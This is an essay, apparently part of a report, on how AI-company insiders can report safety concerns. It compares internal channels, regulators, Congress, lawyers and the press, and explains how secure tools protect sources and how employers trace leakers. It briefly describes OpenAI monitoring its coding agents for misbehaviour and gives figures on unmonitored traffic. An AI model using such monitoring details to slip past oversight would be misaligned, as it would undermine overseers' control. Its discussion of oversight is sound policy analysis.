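In September 2026 OpenAI added a scheme that lets any employee report a case in which a model broke its instructions or safety limits. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those needing a little more investigation within 12. It has set no deadline for complex cases. The scheme could make a worrying result public without a leak, but OpenAI decides what to publish, and the scheme doesn't cover how managers respond.

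### Other companies, and the process SB 53 requires

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises as its models become more capable. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports go to the executive in charge of the safety policy, who was then the co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it has not published. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. An employee who thinks the safety policy itself is too weak could use the forum, but the anonymous channel is for breaches.

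AIWI said in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had yet to publish their policies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had nevertheless scored all five companies two months earlier in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The table shows some of the items, each scored out of 10.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
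|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Range of people covered | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Information about reporting outside the company | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

Even the three highest-scoring companies averaged less than half marks. The scores predate OpenAI's current policy, which now covers former staff, suppliers and shareholders in the European Union. The scores also depend partly on information that outsiders cannot check. xAI and Anthropic said in Future of Life Institute's company survey, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that they had policies but kept them private.

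Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's safety rules. The company must update an employee who reports each month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports with its officers and directors, excluding any whom a report accuses. These duties make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. AIWI pointed out that OpenAI doesn't promise the monthly updates or the quarterly reports in its policy, although it may provide both in practice. OpenAI does let everyone use its anonymous line, while the statute entitles only covered employees to one.

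SB 53 does not require companies to publish their internal reporting policies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has campaigned for them to do so since July 2025, with more than 35 other signatories. AIWI (2025) described publishing the policies as the first step and publishing figures on how well they work as the second. No AI company was regularly publishing such figures by December 2025, though Anthropic had shared some information about use of its channel in a review with METR. Staff therefore have to judge an anonymous reporting line mostly by what they hear from colleagues.

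### State attorneys general

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is the clearest government official for staff in that state to report to, because both section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect reports to him. State law requires his office to keep the identities of callers to its whistleblower hotline confidential during its initial review. An employee can also have a lawyer contact the office without naming the client.

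Bonta has shown he will use his powers against a frontier developer. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. But the attack was already public by then, so the case doesn't show what he would do with a confidential tip about a danger nobody else had noticed. SB 53 requires his office to start publishing anonymised totals of employees' reports in 2027.

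An insider can also help check what companies report about themselves. Under SB 53, developers must notify California's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains. An engineer who knows that her company missed a deadline can report a clear violation that an investigator can confirm without knowing anything about machine learning.

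New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has invited such reports more openly. On 17 September 2026 she urged people who know of dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct at AI companies to come forward (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office takes reports through a confidential portal. According to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*, she can already act against poor data security, and from January 2027 the RAISE Act will let her sue developers that break its disclosure rules.

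James is also building a specialised AI team, which will supply technical expertise for investigations across her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the unit was still recruiting lawyers in late November and appeared to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. California may have AI experts to call on, but an evaluator writing to either office should assume that a lawyer will read her report first, so she would need to explain what the failed test measures and why the result is dangerous.

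### The SEC and Congress

Anyone can send the SEC a tip anonymously. An anonymous tipster who wants to remain eligible for a reward must submit the tip through a lawyer and reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays them. The SEC can demand documents and testimony and bring cases that lead to large fines. But it received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, so a report that doesn't explain how the company misled investors may not be investigated.

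The SEC has a unit of about 30 fraud specialists and lawyers who work on cases involving new technology, including AI. They are well placed to judge whether a company lied to investors, but less so to judge whether a safeguard works. In March 2026, Debevoise still considered AI a priority for the agency, despite the decline in the SEC's enforcement work.

Members of Congress have wider interests than the SEC and can respond faster. The day news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Representative Greg Casar promised to send the company "a demand for transparency", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI could legally ignore a letter from one member, but a committee can order it to produce documents and witnesses. Democrats will choose the committee chairs from January 2027, so the members who have pressed OpenAI hardest may gain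 that power.

Congress has no single system for tips from AI company employees, and anonymity depends on the office that receives the report. In 2024 Senator Grassley's office gave reporters the letter from OpenAI's whistleblowers without revealing their names. But no one can sue a member of Congress for what they say in a hearing, so an insider should agree with the office in advance on what it may make public. Few congressional offices employ anyone who could evaluate a safety test, though they can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has scientific staff.

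### The European AI Office

The European AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. AIWI, which had given limited input on its policies, called it the world's first reporting channel specialised in AI. According to eucrim, employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI developers can use it. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. An anonymous reporter can communicate with the AI Office through a secure inbox, so staff can ask questions, such as which version of a model failed a test, without learning who she is.

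Someone in a hurry could fill in the AI Office's public complaints form by mistake. That form, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, requires people to give their names and contact details.

The European Commission's AI Office is the best equipped to judge an insider's claim about a frontier model. It employs technical specialists to supervise general-purpose AI, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar expertise, but it is a research body rather than a regulator. No figures are known for how often insiders have used the AI Office's reporting tool.

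### Lawyers, expert advice and legal funds

An employee can speak most freely to her own lawyer. Legal privilege generally prevents a court from making either of them reveal what they said to each other to get or give legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, any files she copied, or a request for help with a crime.

An insider who confides in the company's lawyers does not control the attorney-client privilege, which belongs to the company. The company can waive it and use what she said against her, or rely on it to withhold records of how it handled her report. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not promise that the company won't do this in a retaliation case.

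A lawyer may not know whether a test result is alarming. Through AIWI's Third Opinion service, an insider can put the question to independent experts, whom she and AIWI choose together. She writes a question that contains no confidential information, and the experts answer it through a secure platform without learning who she is. For example, she could ask how worrying it would be if a model bypassed a safeguard about a quarter of the time, but she shouldn't write that her company's unreleased model did so in 12 of 50 trials. Even a general question can reveal too much if only one company could have such a model. The experts have no authority over the company, and a reply that the result is serious does not give her legal protection.

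Tomek Korbak's account of his dismissal suggests that taking the same question directly to an outside safety organisation would be riskier. In its reply to the three dismissed researchers, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Such contracts could make these conversations safer if they stated what staff may tell an assessor and protected staff who share it.

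AIWI also runs a Contact Hub, which directs insiders to free lawyers and specialised nonprofits, and offers grants for whistleblowers' legal defence. A grant that covers a few hours of legal advice would help an insider check an NDA, but it would not cover a trial. Psst.org, a nonprofit co-founded by the lawyer Jennifer Gibson, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry.

### The press

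A journalist can't demand documents but can get results quickly. Six days after Kelsey Piper's first article about OpenAI's exit agreements, the company promised not to cancel former employees' vested equity. The complaint that whistleblowers sent to the SEC that summer has no known outcome after more than two years. Publicity worked against the exit agreements partly because they embarrassed OpenAI and needed no technical explanation. A reporter would find it harder to check a claim about a secret safety test, and might have to ask outside experts or the company itself.

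Journalists can agree to keep a source's name secret. California law prevents courts from holding a journalist in contempt for refusing to name a source, though federal courts protect journalists less reliably. But the company can still investigate its own staff to find the source, as OpenAI did after The Information's report on its Astra model.

American whistleblower statutes give little protection to someone who goes to the press. European law sometimes does protect them, as OpenAI acknowledges in the EU appendix to its policy. The appendix describes the conditions slightly more generously than the Whistleblower Directive does, suggesting that an employee may be protected in going public if an internal report goes unanswered. An employee in Dublin could quote that passage if OpenAI disciplined her, but a court would apply the law, not OpenAI's summary of it.

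### The routes compared

The table assumes that the insider is an employee in California, except where it says otherwise.

| Recipient | Legal protection | Anonymity | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Good for suspected violations of law; for lawful dangers, only covered employees | None | Can often delay a release |
| Company's anonymous line | Similar | Name hidden, but details may identify her | Can take the matter to senior leaders or the board |
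| California Attorney General | Similar | Confidential during initial review | Can subpoena and sue |
| SEC | Strong for possible securities violations | Available; a lawyer is needed for a reward | Can subpoena and bring cases that lead to fines |
| Member of Congress | Strong for fraud at a listed company, otherwise uncertain | Depends on the office | Publicity, and subpoenas through a committee |
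| European AI Office | Strong for staff in the EU, weak in California | Available, with a secure inbox | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can fine |
| Her own lawyer | Strong | Conversations normally privileged | None directly |
| Third Opinion | None beyond keeping secrets out of the question | Available | None |
| Journalist | Weak; some exceptions in the EU and Britain | By agreement | Publicity |

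### Whether to report inside first

OpenAI asks staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions where possible because judging them takes a lot of context. For example, an evaluator may not know that another team has already added a second safeguard. A colleague can tell her about it in five minutes, whereas a regulator might take months to find out.

The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. It also reports that about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had reported internally first.

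Those percentages describe different groups, so they do not give the risk of either choice. Suppose that 750 of every 1,000 whistleblowers start inside, and that 100 of the 1,000 suffer retaliation, 95 of whom started inside. The risk would then be about 13% for people who start inside and 2% for the rest. But if 950 of the 1,000 start inside, the risk would be 10% for both groups. The 95% figure shows that internal reporters suffer retaliation, but we can't tell how much safer an outside report is unless we also know how many whistleblowers start inside.

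There is still good reason to expect the risk to differ somewhat by channel, because a manager who hears a complaint in person knows who made it, while a company may not learn of a confidential report to a regulator for months. An anonymous line offers less protection than it seems to. If nine people saw a failed test and only one of them argued against the release, managers would probably suspect her of sending an anonymous report about it. They would also suspect her if the result later reached a regulator or newspaper, even if someone else had sent it.

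Being identifiable has one legal advantage. An employee's dated email to her manager makes it easy to prove that the company knew she had made a report, while an employee fired after reporting anonymously may struggle to prove this.

AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising any high-stakes concern internally. That advice would be excessive for an engineer who wants to question a threshold in a draft test plan. It makes much more sense for an evaluator who believes executives have hidden a failed test, because reporting to them first could give them time to destroy evidence or prepare a reason to dismiss her.

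## What secure communication tools protect and what they do not

Secure communication tools can hide what a source sends and where it came from. But a company looking for a leaker usually starts with who knew the information, and the tools can't hide how few people did.

### How investigators find a source

Reality Winner, whose case Beri and Baker included in their sample, worked for a contractor to the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2017 she printed a secret report about Russian attacks on American election systems and mailed it to The Intercept. The news site showed the government a copy to check that it was genuine. According to the FBI's affidavit, creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. The NSA's records showed that six people had printed it. Investigators checked their work computers and found that only Winner had exchanged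 emails with The Intercept, and those emails were about a podcast, not the report. The published copy also had faint yellow dots, which many colour printers add to record the machine's serial number and the time of printing.

Encryption does not stop people from being incriminated by metadata, which is information about a communication other than its contents, such as who contacted whom and when. In 2018, a court let investigators record which phones Natalie Edwards, a Treasury official, was in contact with, but not what she wrote. They saw her exchange about 70 messages with a BuzzFeed News reporter on an encrypted app in about 20 minutes, the day after he published an article based on confidential bank reports. She later pleaded guilty.

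A private company can't get an order like that by itself, but it already holds its own records. Palazzolo reports in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* that OpenAI's staff constantly discuss their work on the messaging app Slack. OpenAI also monitors the AI agents that its engineers use to write code. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covers the full conversation between engineer and agent in standard internal setups, and that less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored. The monitor is meant to catch agents that misbehave, and people see only the conversations it flags. Still, an engineer who asks an agent to collect every failed safety test leaves a record that the company might later search for another reason.

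OpenAI reportedly also uses AI to search for leakers. When a news article about the company appears, its security staff paste the text into a custom version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and emails, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. The program finds files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. This account comes from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information, and it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone. It would miss a source who learned the information in conversation, and it would list everyone who had permission to open the file, whether or not they did. But it takes little enough effort that staff could produce a first list of suspects after every article.

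A company can also mark its documents in advance. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending staff what looked like the same email, with a different pattern of single and double spaces between sentences in each copy. Each gap can be single or double, so 12 gaps give 4,096 different copies, enough for a company of 3,000 people. Retyping the email would remove the pattern, but a company can vary the wording instead.

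Writing style is weaker evidence, though it can be useful when there are few suspects. In 2013 the computer scientist Patrick Juola compared a detective novel by "Robert Galbraith" with books by four possible authors. J.K. Rowling was the closest match, and she admitted writing it. An employer with years of each suspect's emails could make a similar comparison, although a short tip provides much less text than a novel.

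### What each tool hides, and from whom

Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which scrambles each message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's device can read it. Signal, the phone company and anyone who runs the local network can't read the contents. Signal also keeps very little metadata. When a grand jury demanded a user's records in 2016, Signal could provide only the date the account was created and the date it last connected.

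Encryption doesn't protect messages from someone holding the unlocked phone. OpenAI's investigators asked the three researchers the company later fired to unlock their phones, so they didn't need to break Signal's encryption to see who the researchers had been talking to. Signal's disappearing-messages setting deletes the messages, but the investigators could see that it was on. According to Hindustan Times, Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the setting as a reason for firing them. People who use it to guard against spies can therefore appear to be hiding evidence.

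AI agents create another way around encryption. Meredith Whittaker, who runs Signal, warns that an agent allowed to read a user's screen or operate their apps can copy messages the phone has already decrypted (Nolan, 2025, *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging*). AI company staff probably use such agents more than most people do.

Tor hides a user's location on the internet. It encrypts her traffic in three layers and sends it through three relays run by volunteers, each of which removes one layer. The first relay receives her internet address and the last receives the website's address, but no relay receives both. Her visit reaches the website from the last relay's address, so the website's operator can't identify her unless she reveals who she is.

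The network a whistleblower connects from can normally still detect that she is using Tor. In December 2013 a Harvard student, Eldo Kim, used Tor to send anonymous bomb threats to avoid an exam. Harvard's records showed that he had connected to Tor through the university's wireless network in the hours before the emails arrived, and he confessed when the FBI questioned him. Tor had hidden his address from the people who received the threats, but he was one of few people on campus using it. Someone who can watch both ends of a Tor connection may also be able to link a user to the site she visits by matching the timing of the traffic.

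Newsrooms use SecureDrop to receive documents through Tor. Each newsroom runs its own server, so no outside email provider holds a list of its sources. A source doesn't give a name or email address, but gets a random passphrase that she can use later to read replies. The server encrypts each file as it arrives, and in the standard design journalists can decrypt it only on a separate computer that never connects to the internet. A hacker who later copied the server's stored files therefore couldn't read them.

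GlobaLeaks is free software that newsrooms, public agencies and companies can adapt for their own reporting sites. A whistleblower answers a questionnaire, attaches any files and receives a 16-digit code for checking replies. The organisation decides who reads the reports and whether people must use Tor. If it accepts ordinary browsers, the operator of the whistleblower's network may be able to see that she visited the site, but not what she wrote. Small organisations can also use a hosted service such as Hush Line, whose *Open Source Whistleblower Software Without Self-Hosting* advertises encrypted tip lines for journalists and lawyers who don't want to run a server.

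| Tool | What it hides | What can still expose the source |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Message contents, from Signal and the networks in between | Either person's unlocked phone |
| Tor | The user's internet address, from the website | Records showing that she used Tor |
| SecureDrop | Files and the source's address, from outsiders | Marks in the files, or details that the newsroom publishes |
| GlobaLeaks | Reports, from people without permission to read them | An ordinary browser, or a recipient who tells the company |

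None of these tools protects what a source does before she opens them. In September 2026, SecureDrop's *Warning sources against using AI chatbots* advised newsrooms to tell sources not to use chatbots, or search engines while logged in, when preparing a disclosure, because investigators could use their chat and search histories against them. The danger is greater for people who work at the company that makes the chatbot. For example, an OpenAI evaluator who asked ChatGPT to edit her complaint about OpenAI would be sending the company a draft.

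### Forty readers and two objectors

An employer may be able to narrow down who leaked a document without breaking the encryption the source used. Suppose a newspaper publishes the results of an internal safety test, and the source used her own phone and SecureDrop to send them. Forty employees had permission to read the report, but the document system shows that eight of them opened it that month, and two of those eight had objected to the project in meetings.

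Without other evidence, each of the 40 people has a 2.5% chance of being the source. If the investigators assume that the source opened the report that month, each of the remaining eight has a 12.5% chance. They may also think that someone who objected is ten times as likely to leak as someone who didn't. Each of the two objectors then counts as ten people and the other six as one each, for a total of 26.

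| What investigators take into account | Each objector | Each of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to read the report | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Opening it that month | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Objecting to the project | 38% | 4% |

The investigators now see a 77% chance that one of the two objectors is the source. If one of them also talks to outside auditors, and the investigators think this triples the odds that she is the source, the chance that it is her rises to 65%. An American company doesn't need to prove its suspicion in court before it dismisses her. Better encryption would not change these numbers, because the investigators never looked at the message.

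The figures depend on a guess about how likely objectors are to leak, and that guess could be badly wrong. People who can complain openly may have less reason to leak. If investigators thought objectors were only three times as likely to leak as others, they would give each objector a 25% chance of being the source. The source might also be someone who read the report in an earlier month, or who saw it on a colleague's screen and never opened it. In that case, the investigators could accuse an innocent critic while the real source kept her job.

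OpenAI's search for the source of The Information's article on its Astra model had some of the same features. Anyone looking for critics of the design would have quickly found Balesni, who had posted a link that summer to Ryan Greenblatt's proposal against less transparent model designs in a Slack channel with two dozen staff, including OpenAI's chief scientist. All three of the researchers OpenAI fired had recently posted on X about the dangers of AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

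There is no proof that OpenAI chose its suspects that way, and the company says it did not fire them for raising concerns. Korbak and Balesni had also been in contact with Greenblatt, whom the investigators suspected. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and executives. If so, having permission to talk to outsiders did not keep them from becoming suspects.

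An objection is weaker evidence when many people share it. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports the researchers' letter as claiming that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for an industry-wide slowdown. Investigators would have learned much less from an employee's signature on it than from the employee being one of two people to object in a meeting.

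The recipient of a tip can also affect how many people the company could suspect. If a regulator demands one obscure report by its exact title, it reveals that somebody told it about that report. If it instead asks for every safety test from the same quarter, the company can't easily tell which one prompted the request.

### Why anonymity can weaken a retaliation claim

A company can't punish an employee for a report if it has no idea she made one. But anonymity makes retaliation harder to prove. Under the Labor Department's rules for Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, she has to show that the employer "knew or suspected" that she had made a protected report.

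The employer's suspicion is enough, and the whistleblower can prove it with indirect evidence. Suppose an evaluator at a listed company reports a fraud anonymously to the SEC in March. In April the company's lawyers ask her whether she has contacted the agency, and the company fires her a week later. The questions and the timing would help her case. If the company had instead laid her off in April along with 60 others and never asked about the report, she would probably lose, even if a manager had privately guessed that she had made it.

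California's Section 1102.5 goes further and also forbids an employer from retaliating because it "believes" that an employee disclosed information or may do so. If a company wrongly blamed an objector for a colleague's report to the Attorney General, she could therefore have a claim. She would be much less likely to have one if the company thought she had talked to a newspaper. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive expressly protects people whose employers identify them after they report anonymously.

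Some whistleblowers use their names because being known can protect them. As Beri and Baker point out, retaliation against a named whistleblower is easier to recognise, which may discourage an employer from trying it. But this deters only employers that care about being seen to retaliate. A whistleblower also can't become anonymous again after revealing her name.

Reporting through a lawyer lets an employee put off that choice. The lawyer can send the report without naming her and keep dated proof that it came from her. If the company starts to treat her as a suspect, the lawyer can write to say that she made a protected report, so the company can't then claim that it didn't know. In the example above, a letter sent the day after the company's lawyers questioned her would have reached the company before it dismissed her.

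The letter can't prove what the company knew earlier, and it may come too late. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that it is not evidence of retaliation when an employer carries out a plan it was already considering. An employee who waits until her manager has drafted her dismissal may therefore gain little from identifying herself.

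A whistleblower can also lose the confidentiality of her legal advice by writing to her lawyer on a work computer. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Company* (2011), a California appeal court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not privileged because she had sent them from a work account after the company warned staff that it might monitor their messages. The court compared this to consulting a lawyer in the employer's conference room, in a loud voice, with the door open.

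### Arguments for and against dedicated channels

Most journalists and regulators receive tips from every industry, whereas a secure channel dedicated to AI staff, such as the services AIWI runs or the European AI Office's tool, can advise people before they have done anything risky. Beri and Baker recommend that a government whistleblower office include an advice service, partly because whistleblowers are often under great stress. They cite a study of 26 people who reported pharmaceutical companies, half of whom had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks or insomnia. Someone in that state may send far more than she needs to, or send it to the wrong person. An adviser could tell her that a regulator needs one page of a report, not the whole project folder.

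A secure inbox may also persuade people that reporting is worthwhile, because staff can use it to tell sources what happened to their reports, which they can't do with a one-way tip line. In at least 40% of Beri and Baker's 30 cases, doubts that anyone would act had discouraged the whistleblower.

Whistleblower channels also need little new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to check whether countries are following agreed rules on AI. It rates whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, while several of the alternatives depend on hardware that engineers have yet to perfect. But it calls the programmes' effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. When only a few people know about a violation, outsiders most need an insider to report it, but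 that insider is also the hardest to keep anonymous.

Critics worry that anonymity makes it easier to lie. In at least a third of Beri and Baker's cases the whistleblower seemed to have a grudge, although a person with a grudge can still be telling the truth. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they lead to undeserved penalties. In the year it received about 25,000 tips, the SEC gave awards to only 47 people, so it does not act on everything it receives. But sorting tips takes staff, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 people do this at the SEC, or roughly 500 to 830 tips per person per year. A small nonprofit that received even a few hundred technical claims could miss an important one.

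A harder objection is that a channel could leak dangerous information. If it stores files from five AI companies, a thief who breaks into it may learn how to defeat five sets of safeguards. Encryption reduces this risk but can't remove it, because somebody has to read the reports. The channel can limit the damage by refusing material it doesn't need. AIWI's Third Opinion asks for questions without confidential details, and Baker and colleagues also envision narrowly scoped, non-public reporting. But experts may be unable to judge a warning without seeing the test behind it.

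Infiltration is also a danger. Compton and Casiano (2026) report in *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* that federal prosecutors allege an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in a room where executives discussed research and product plans. If the allegation is true, it shows why companies investigate their own staff, but it is weak evidence against whistleblower channels, since the engineer would not have needed one. A spy would gain more by working for the channel and reading what insiders at several companies send. The channel's operator would need to vet its staff and limit which reports each of them can open, as AI companies do with their own secrets.

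Companies might also respond to unofficial channels by restricting the official ones. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three dismissed researchers feared OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR in its comments to Fortune, but Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. With such rules, an employee could show that a conversation was allowed, and a company could identify one that wasn't.

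Secure tools may also make people overconfident. SecureDrop's website has instructions for visitors to open Tor Browser and return, followed by the sentence "You are now anonymous online." This fairly describes the connection, but an evaluator might take it to mean that her employer can't identify her. If she is one of two people who objected to the project, the most useful thing the people running a channel can do is ask her, before she sends a document, how many colleagues have seen it.
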